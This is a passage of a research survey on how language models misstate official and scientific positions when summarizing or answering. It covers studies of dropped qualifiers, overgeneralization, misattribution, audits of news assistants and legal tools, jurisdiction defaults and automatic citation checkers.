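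Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B summarized each document for another clinician and also rewrote it for patients. They left out between 45% and 67% of the marked conditions. When they mentioned a condition, they kept the original degree of certainty in only 34% to 46% of cases. They removed the qualifying words and stated the condition as definite in 38% to 45%, and made the statement more doubtful in only about 1% to 2%.

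The rates are approximate. Two reviewers checked a sample and found that the program had marked 82% of the phrases correctly. If the program attached a qualifier to the wrong condition, a faithful summary could appear to drop the qualifier, so the true rate of dropped qualifiers may be lower.

Du and colleagues also showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts and asked how certain each one was. It chose the right level 78% of the time. The model could therefore usually recognize qualifiers, but it often left them out when summarizing.

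A summary can also widen a claim while keeping its hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three changes, which these examples from their study illustrate:

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
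| From the people studied to a whole category | Two doses of dulaglutide worked better than a placebo for blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients |
| From past to present tense | Among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk |
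| From a description to advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet for patients who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach |

The change of tense in the second example also turned an association into a cause.

Given a simple request to summarize 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B introduced at least one conclusion broader than the original's in 71% of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. Overall, the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. These figures include some harmless changes, such as a switch to the present tense, which researchers often use for well-supported findings. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. They counted any broadening as a fault because the user had asked only for a summary.

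Newer systems still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search many documents and write a report with citations. For each conclusion in a report, language models collected the evidence for and against it from the cited documents, then scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. Across four sets of questions, the share of materially overstated conclusions was 23% to 32% for the two GPT-5.6 systems, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

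These shares are probably too high, because in a sample of 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of those that the automatic scorer had marked as materially overstated. The questions were also about research topics, not official positions. But the errors were familiar ones, such as dropping the conditions under which a result held, or combining separate findings into a conclusion that no source had tested.

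### Opinions that lose their speaker

Identifying the speaker also qualifies a statement. "A senator said the app is dangerous" commits only the senator to the claim, and removing "A senator said" presents it as fact.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this error in tools that journalists use. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They gave 10, 100 or all 300 documents to Gemini and Google's NotebookLM, and 10 or 100 to ChatGPT, which could take no more than 100. They then asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

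One of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence and found unsupported statements in 12 of 40 answers. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% (2 of 15) for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. With so few answers, chance could explain the difference. The paper is inconsistent about which of ChatGPT and Gemini gave 10 answers and which gave 15, but the rate is 40% either way. Hagar and colleagues treat the figures as a rough guide.

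When the tools made errors, they usually described a document's purpose or audience without any basis in the text, or reported an opinion as fact. They rarely invented names or numbers. One answer stated TikTok's dangers as undisputed fact when the source was a senator's remarks at a hearing. Some answers kept a hedge but dropped the speaker, using phrases such as "is seen as" without identifying who saw it that way. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift, but they did not report how often it occurred.

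A reader who checks only names, dates and figures would miss most of these errors.

### Models can read institutional documents fairly well

Models that make these errors may still be able to understand official documents. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) tested GPT models on the International Monetary Fund's Article IV staff reports, which assess the economies of member countries, usually every year. Economists and models answered the same questionnaire about how well each report covered the links between a country's financial sector and its wider economy.

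For the 2024 reports, the more advanced models matched the economists' answers on 76% to 81% of the yes-or-no questions. The models and the economists also rated the reports from 1 to 4. They agreed on whether a report deserved at least a 3 in 71% to 75% of cases, but almost never gave exactly the same overall score. The models tended to give higher ratings.

Ganum and Atashbar saw no significant fabrication. More often, a model quoted a real passage but gave it too much weight. One question was whether a report discussed financial policies outside a given list, and models often answered yes because the report mentioned financial technology or deposit insurance. The economists generally thought such mentions were too slight to count. Because the models had to justify their answers with quotations, reviewers could see where the models' readings differed from the economists'.

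The questionnaire asked what the reports covered, not how firmly IMF staff had stated their views, so its results are better evidence of reading comprehension than of faithful summarizing. The paper carries a notice, as JECFA's monograph on aspartame does, that its views are not necessarily those of the institution on its cover. A summary that credited those views to the IMF would name the wrong speaker.

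### A lost confidence label is hard to restore

Earlier experiments with IPCC reports suggest that if a summary drops a label such as "medium confidence", readers who try to infer it from the rest of the sentence will be wrong about half the time or more. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 labelled statements, removed the labels from 300 of them and asked models to guess the level. There were four choices, because "very low confidence" almost never appears in the final reports. GPT-4 guessed correctly 44% of the time, or 47% after seeing four examples. Three educated people with no expertise in climate science were right 36% of the time. All three models in the study overstated the confidence of statements that the IPCC had labelled low or medium.

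The same researchers repeated the test on newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). Without a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 48.7%. Giving a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, more time to reason tended to make it more overconfident. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3%, probably in part because the IPCC reports are online and the model could find the original sentence with its label. These models are now old, but newer ones face the same difficulty, because the label records a judgment about evidence that the sentence may not contain.

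### Plain language and human summarizers

Plain language does not have to remove qualifications. "May" is as plain a word as "does". The invented recommendation could read: *The panel suggests a supervised balance class for people over 65 who have fallen twice in the past year. It may reduce falls, but the evidence is weak, and some people may prefer not to go.*

Models are less likely to preserve the original degree of certainty when they simplify. In the test by Du and colleagues, they preserved it for 34% to 39% of the conditions they mentioned in summaries for patients, compared with 43% to 46% in summaries for clinicians. Patients are also less able than clinicians to notice a missing qualifier.

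Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*. They had GPT-4 rewrite 275 abstracts of cancer reviews from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Readers needed about 13 years of education to understand the reviews' published plain-language summaries, but only about 8 for the simplest of GPT-4's versions. The rewriting never changed whether a review's conclusion counted as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear.

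However, the "conclusive" category covered both moderate- and high-quality evidence, so the test would not have detected a change from "probably reduces" to "reduces". GPT-4's versions also scored higher than the published summaries on a measure of confident language (67 to 50).

How models compare with people at summarizing depends on who writes the human summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarize research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

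The summaries that Cochrane researchers write of their own reviews for the public are a lower standard to compare a model against. In a blinded trial, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 18 reviews with the published ones. Two of the paper's co-authors made all the assessments, and found that ChatGPT-4o described the limits of the evidence well enough in 23 of 36, and the human writers in 13. ChatGPT-4o had a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. The researchers had refined this prompt after early versions led the model to omit content or change the meaning.

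The texts that models summarize may also be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The timing is consistent with researchers' writing tools removing hedges but does not prove that they do, and other fields may differ.

### Which prompts and formats help

A general instruction to be accurate can make summaries less accurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Lowering the temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but chat applications often do not offer this setting.

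Specific instructions work better. When Du and colleagues told their models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share of conditions that kept their original certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, but it reached at best 63% in clinician summaries and 48% in patient versions.

An instruction to keep qualifications also depends on the model having read them. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Both relied mostly on search results, which may not include a document's reservations. The researchers then had both models write new reports with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both. These are the shares of materially overstated conclusions:

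| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search with instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents with instructions | 12 | 25 |

Each change alone helped somewhat, but together they more than halved overstatement for both models. This suggests that, when asking for a summary of an official position, it helps to supply the complete text and name the features to keep: the body speaking, its exact verb, the grade or confidence label, and the people and conditions the statement covers.

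A fixed format might make omissions easier to see. Maida and colleagues suggest putting the recommendation and the quality of its evidence in separate fields, though they did not test this. A short quotation beside each field would let a reader compare the wording, as the IMF reviewers could. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers questions for checking the summary, including whether it omits hedges or attributes a particular source's claim to a broader consensus.

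The experiments with prompts measured whether summaries kept the strength and scope of a claim, but not whether they attributed it to the right speaker. A researcher could test that by having models summarize a regulator's report that quotes several companies, with and without an instruction to name the source of every opinion, and counting how many of the companies' claims the summaries present as the regulator's own.

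## What audits of chatbots and court filings show

The experiments described so far mostly used questions and texts that researchers had prepared. Audits examine products people already use, or errors that have already reached a court. They are closer to everyday use, but their figures depend heavily on how the cases were chosen, and some well-known collections of errors cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

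### News questions in 18 countries

One of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so the results describe products now well out of date.

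All the broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organizers started with questions that audiences had typed into search engines, then kept those that the most broadcasters had covered. They did not try to pick difficult questions. Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers, but the main figures come from 2,709 answers to the core questions.

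The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They marked a problem as significant if it could materially affect the answer, for instance by misleading the reader about the facts. These are the percentages of answers with significant problems:

| Problem | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45 | 36 | 37 | 30 | 76 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 24 | 15 | 15 | 72 |
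| Missing context | 14 | 10 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Accuracy varied much less. About 20% of all answers had a significant factual error or misquotation, and each assistant fell between 18% and 22%.

The sourcing figure needs more care, because Gemini alone produced over half of the failures, and the rate drops from 31% to 18% without it. The journalists also counted an answer with no direct links as a significant sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had none. In addition, 54% of Gemini's answers included a claim about sources that was wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to RTVE" with no link to the Spanish broadcaster. The prompts may have encouraged this, since each one began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

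The 31% therefore doesn't measure how often assistants credit statements to the wrong body. A closer measure is 15%, the share of answers citing the broadcasters' own reporting that significantly misstated or misquoted it.

The 2,709 answers also cover only 30 questions, and a different set of questions could have given quite different totals. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind also ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists were stricter than others. The broadcasters' teams rechecked every problem marked as significant, which guards against false alarms better than against missed errors.

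The BBC had run a smaller audit six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. This suggests improvement, but the questions had changed, and the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

### What the assistants got wrong about laws and officials

The audit gives no separate rate for questions about institutions, but its published examples show that errors seen in controlled tests also occur in products the public uses.

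| Assistant | What it reported | What the record showed | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Czech law prohibits surrogacy | Czech law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it | Invented rule |
| Gemini | It would become illegal to buy disposable vapes in Britain | The change made it illegal to sell or supply them | Scope too broad |
| ChatGPT | Olaf Scholz was Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg was NATO's secretary general | Both had left office | Stale answer |
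| ChatGPT | Ukraine's president called a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | The economy minister said it | Misattribution |
| Copilot | US tariffs matched those of trading partners | The White House claimed this, and several economists refuted it | Missing speaker |
| Gemini | The US Geological Survey estimated that an earthquake's death toll "could exceed 10,000" | Its model gave a 35% probability of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths | Missing probability |

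Some of the changes were small enough to pass for editing. Asked about Türkiye and the EU, Perplexity gave an unattributed quotation that ended "EU membership criteria remain unmet". The original statement, which the German broadcaster ZDF had correctly credited to the European Parliament, said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's version turned the Parliament's refusal to negotiate the criteria into a claim that Türkiye had not met them.

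Linking to the right official source did not prevent mistakes. Gemini reported that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items" and cited a White House page. According to that page, the tariffs were a punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking. Gemini had confused the reason for the tariffs with the goods they covered.

Perplexity also treated a lack of coverage as a denial. It found nothing from the Georgian broadcaster GPB on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. The same reasoning would be dangerous with a regulator, because an agency that has never assessed a substance has not declared it safe. In another answer, Gemini presented the BBC, which reports medical advice but does not issue it, as a health authority by describing a consensus "from the BBC News and other health authorities".

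The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 core and local questions, or about 0.5%. Some of those refusals were mistakes, such as Copilot's refusal to discuss a major Norwegian criminal case. According to the EBU, journalists' feedback suggested that checking a single answer could take several hours.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers can also use commercial tools that search a legal database before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* reports a 2024 test of three of them: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers wrote more than 200 queries by hand, registered them in advance so they could not drop inconvenient ones unnoticed, and checked the answers by hand.

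They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. An answer could therefore be right about the law and still count as a hallucination because its citation did not support it. This definition covers citation correctness, which a tally of invented cases would miss, but not citation faithfulness.

According to the summary in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), the commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two and answered only 42% of the queries accurately. About a quarter of its answers were therefore neither accurate nor hallucinated. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the queries accurately.

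These are real error rates, because the researchers knew how many queries they had asked. But they designed the queries to expose weaknesses, so the rates do not estimate how often a tool fails in ordinary legal work. With about 200 queries, a figure of 33% also has a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

Demir compares these rates with the 58% or more that Dahl and colleagues found for general-purpose models. The two studies used different questions, so the difference in rates does not show how much a legal database helps. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same questions with and without the database.

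### Why a count of court cases is not an error rate

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court matters that involve AI hallucinations. By October 2026, according to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from that year. Most came from filings by lawyers or people representing themselves, but the database also includes orders written by judges.

The total shows that the problem is widespread and that courts are dealing with it more often. It does not show how often a model gets a citation wrong, or whether models are getting worse. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

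recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share with a false citation × share of those that someone notices and records.

An invented example shows how the count can rise while the error rate falls:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with a false citation | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of those noticed and recorded | 10% | 20% |
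| Recorded cases | 200 | 800 |

The number of recorded cases quadruples even though the error rate has halved, because more people are using AI and because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for its mistakes. The database supplies only the last row, the number of recorded cases, which could also have risen this much because of a higher error rate.

Even the second row would describe filings rather than models. A lawyer may correct a model's draft before filing it or submit it unread, so an error rate for filings would reflect both the model's reliability and its users' diligence. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

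In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Some of these matters may also include invented cases. The 42% probably understates how common this error is relative to fabrication, because invented cases are easier to detect. But some of the errors may be the lawyers' own, since lawyers misdescribed precedents long before they had chatbots. Without the drafts, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the lawyer introduced the mistake.

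To estimate how often filings prepared with AI contain hallucinated citations, researchers could draw a random sample of filings from a court's records, check every citation, and find out which filings were prepared with AI. The last step would be the hardest, since few people volunteer that information. Repeated tests are a better way to track whether the models themselves are improving. Across eight generations of ChatGPT, the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline.

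Courts and professional bodies have acted on the cases without waiting for an estimate of how often they occur. Appeals courts have imposed fees and fines and have referred lawyers for discipline. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, and its State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. This wording would cover invented holdings as well as invented cases, so it is relevant to the 933 matters involving real authorities.

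### The right answer for the wrong country

An answer can describe a law accurately and still be useless because the law applies in another country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested whether the language of a question leads a model to assume a particular country. They were concerned about people, such as immigrants and international students, who live under one country's rules but prefer to write in the language of another.

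The study used 60 short prompts on topics such as taxes, labour rights and health care. The prompts named no country, agency or statute. One was "unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher prepared matching English and Chinese versions. Seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese ones, answered each version under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers.

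One person labelled the country whose rules each answer mainly described. An answer that compared several countries or kept to general principles counted as having no single country. A second person labelled 150 of the answers independently and agreed with the first on 83% of them. These are the results for all seven models together:

| Instruction | English: US rules (%) | English: no single country (%) | Chinese: China's rules (%) | Chinese: no single country (%) |
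|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24 | 72 | 51 | 48 |
| Be helpful and concise | 25 | 73 | 45 | 53 |
| Give only one answer | 75 | 9 | 53 | 43 |

When they weren't pressed to choose, the models answered most English-language questions in general terms or by comparing countries. When asked for a single answer, they described US rules three times as often. For Chinese-language questions, they described China's rules about half the time under every instruction. They almost never described US rules in answer to a Chinese-language question, or China's rules in answer to an English-language one.

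The language of the question affected which country's rules a model described much more than the developer's nationality did. Across the three conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 described US rules in 43% of its answers to English questions and in none of its answers to Chinese ones. DeepSeek's model described China's rules in 48% of its answers to Chinese questions and 7% of its answers to English ones. When told to give one answer to an English question, the Chinese developers' models described US rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the US developers' models.

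English-language training text may mention US institutions more often, and Chinese-language text may mostly concern institutions in mainland China. Wang and Suresh consider this plausible but did not test it. They say human feedback during training, slight differences in translation or hidden instructions from the companies could also contribute.

The audit measures a model's default when language is the only clue to the user's country. The 75% is therefore not the share of English-speaking users who get the wrong country's law. Wang and Suresh deliberately left out the country, but many real users would mention it, and some of those who don't live in the United States. They also used the companies' programming interfaces or ran the models themselves, whereas a consumer app may have access to its user's approximate location. They did not check whether the answers described the rules correctly.

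Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season that Canadian accountants had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to their clients. A reader who checked that advice against its sources might well find that it matched an official US page. The model should ask which country the user means, or at least state at the start which country's rules it is describing. Users can get the same benefit by naming the country in their question.

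### When the official position is itself in dispute

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Limiting a chatbot to official sources should remove one cause of error, the text that other people write about an institution, but it also makes the chatbot depend on whatever the institution currently publishes.

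The day after the America.gov chatbot launched, CBS News published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist who is the network's medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and reported both right and wrong answers. Because one journalist chose the questions, and several were about politically disputed subjects, the test cannot give an error rate for government information in general. It is more useful for showing that an answer can be right in two senses.

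The chatbot's health answers cite agencies under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 2025 the CDC's website changed to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported. Large studies have found no such link. By August 2026, many pediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine advice, and some were writing their own, according to Brown's *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026).

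Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the CDC's website says about vaccines and autism, at a time when the page still carries the November 2025 change. These invented answers show why an auditor needs to judge the report of the position separately from the medical claim:

| Answer | As a report of the CDC's website | As medical information |
|---|---|---|
| The CDC's website suggests that vaccines may cause autism. | Correct | Misleading without the contrary evidence |
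| The CDC's website rejects any link between vaccines and autism. | Stale | The claim it credits to the CDC is sound |
| Vaccines may cause autism. | Omits the speaker | Presents a disputed claim as fact |
| The CDC's website suggests a link, but large studies have found none. | Correct | Sound |

An auditor who gave each answer only one mark would have to choose between grading its medical accuracy and grading its agreement with the agency's official pages. A chatbot graded only on accuracy could pass while reporting a position the agency had abandoned, and one graded only on agreement could pass while giving a parent dangerous advice. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs the medical evidence, while a lawyer or journalist may need to know exactly what the agency published, however poor the evidence for it.

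A chatbot limited to one government's sources would have trouble giving the fourth answer. It can quote the CDC accurately, but its permitted sources may not include studies that contradict the CDC or professional bodies that disagree with it. A system that reports official positions therefore needs a way to tell users when other qualified bodies dispute a position, without changing how it describes that position.

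The America.gov chatbot at first contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including his false claim to have won the 2020 election, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). An answer based on official records can thus conflict with statements by the head of the same government, so a question about "the government's position" on the election has to name the body that issued it.

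The chatbot soon stopped answering some political questions, though it kept contradicting the president on others. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found on 30 September that some users got answers about the election and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol while others got refusals. Legum described the change as censorship. Whatever the reason, test results from the first morning may not apply to the system people used that evening. Auditors should ask each question more than once and save every answer with its time and a copy of the official page as it read at that moment.

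## How well automatic checkers catch unsupported attributions

In the audits of chatbots and legal tools, people compared answers with sources by hand, which can take hours for a single answer. Researchers and companies have therefore built automatic checkers, programs that compare each statement in an answer with its cited source. In tests, these checkers have found invented sources fairly reliably, but misreported sources less reliably. Most of these tests also did not cover whether the source was still in force.

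### How a checker works

A typical checker works in four steps.

1. It splits the answer into claims, each of which makes a single assertion.
2. It finds the source cited for each claim, and ideally the exact passage.
3. It judges whether the passage supports the claim. Older checkers use a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Newer ones often put the question to a large language model.
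4. It combines the judgments into a score for the answer or a list of claims for a person to review.

In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) built a checker of this kind for long answers about cryptocurrency. It sorts claims into those stated directly in the retrieved data, those that follow from the data by simple reasoning, and those with no support.

A mistake in an early step affects the later ones. If the first step shortens "the insurer argued that the claim was late" to "the claim was late", the later steps check whether the claim was late instead of whether the insurer argued that it was.

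Two older methods, now mainly of historical interest, defined what automatic checkers should measure, and later checkers still use their ideas. The first is attribution to identified sources (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). A statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]". The reader must first be able to understand the statement in context. For example, a reader can't judge "It reaffirmed the limit" without knowing which body "it" is.

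The second is ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues that automated the judgment and produced two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A statement without a citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation counts if its statement is fully supported and the citation either supports the statement alone or is needed for the full set to support it.

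Here is how ALCE would score an invented answer about aspartame:

| Statement | Sources cited | Statement supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. | 2023 joint press release; report of JECFA's 24th meeting | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| JECFA's acceptable daily intake is conditional on validation of the toxicology studies. | Report of JECFA's 24th meeting | Yes | 1 of 1 |
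| IARC recommended warning labels. | IARC's 2024 monograph | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 2 out of 3 (67%), and citation precision is 2 out of 4 (50%). The second statement gets full marks on both and would also pass the AIS test, although JECFA dropped that condition decades ago.

### A checker that works on one dataset may fail on another

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested whether a checker's good score on one set of answers predicts a good score on another, which matters to anyone choosing a checker by its published score. The study ran eight automatic checkers on 1,610 sentences from four datasets and another 2,150 from a fifth, HAGRID. People had already labelled each sentence as supported or unsupported by the cited evidence.

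The table shows results for four of the eight scorers. Each figure is the chance that the scorer rates a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect scorer 1. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and MiniCheck is a small model built to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | General inference model | MiniCheck |
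|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The inference model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. Long evidence may be part of the reason, since LFQA's passages run to about 320 words, while HAGRID, where the same model was also the best, uses short quotations. Answer length alone does not explain the difference, because HAGRID's answers are about as long as LFQA's. The study could not isolate the cause, but a weakness with long evidence would matter when the source is a judgment or scientific assessment.

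Ding and colleagues also tried selecting the scorer with the best average on three of the four main datasets and using it on the fourth. For LFQA, they selected the inference model, which scored 0.53. For AttributedQA, they selected BERTScore, which scored 0.69 where 0.90 was possible. On average, scorers selected this way scored 0.17 below the best available scorer. Using MiniCheck on every dataset reduced that gap to 0.04, but MiniCheck was chosen with hindsight.

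Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model prompted to act as the judge, was more consistent, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets. It cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and gave no usable score for 15% of the sentences.

In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 sentences. The two models agreed with each other at 0.83, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed with the human labels at only about 0.47, so they evidently made some of the same mistakes.

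None of these datasets consists of official positions. An institution that wants to check summaries of its own rulings would need to have people label a sample of those summaries, then test several checkers on that sample.

### Checking a claim against a judgment

Courts and lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in brackets saying what the case decided, such as "holding that the crime is a bail-qualifying offense". These notes are useful for testing checkers because each attributes a single statement to a single source. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used them as the pattern for PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025.

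They took 180 notes from real briefs as examples and had a language model write 849 supported claims about 85 decisions. They then gave the model each full decision again and had it alter the claims in seven ways. Four produced claims that the decision contradicts: swapping a name for another in the same decision, reversing the outcome, changing a condition, and crediting the majority's holding to the dissent or vice versa. The other three produced claims that the decision neither supports nor contradicts: citing a precedent the decision never mentions, saying that the court had declined to address an argument nobody raised, and adding a plausible detail such as the length of a defendant's sentence.

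Seven models then read each full decision alongside one claim and labeled the claim as supported, refuted or not found. The best reached 97% accuracy. About half of the claims were refuted, so always answering "refuted" would have scored about 50%. The models were worse at noticing missing support than at noticing contradictions, and accuracy dropped most on invented but plausible precedents. The remaining errors included unsupported claims that models labeled as supported.

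The 97% score is compatible with Verma's finding that models caught only 37% to 61% of citations to the wrong page of a court opinion, because the tasks differ. PARCEL's altered claims conflict with the decision as a whole or go beyond it. In Verma's hardest cases, the claim was unaltered, and the task was to detect that the cited page did not support it.

Verma also measured how often models rejected valid citations. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of the valid citations but caught 37% of the wrong pages, the lowest share of any model. GPT-4o caught the most, 61%, but rejected 35% of the valid citations. Explicitly telling models to verify support on the cited page raised the share of wrong pages they caught in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also rejected more valid citations. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length, it caught 60% of the wrong pages instead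 of 49% and rejected slightly fewer valid citations.

### Checkers that look up the source themselves

A court clerk checking a suspicious brief must first find the cases it cites. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can run searches and read documents in several steps, could both find the cases and check them.

The researchers first measured how often ChatGPT gets case citations wrong. They collected court filings with AI-generated errors, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which was once the default free version. They then checked more than 8,000 case citations in the resulting documents against CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one.

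A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise from GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Obscure cases take longer to verify, so readers may spend more time checking citations even when the error rate falls.

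These rates leave out real cases that the document misdescribes, so they are a lower limit. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the rates don't cover later models.

To test the checkers, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts. A thousand were excerpts from US appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements of a case's main holding that language models had written for the study by Dahl and colleagues. The researchers checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. They used 390 of the 1,300 texts for the final test and the rest for development.

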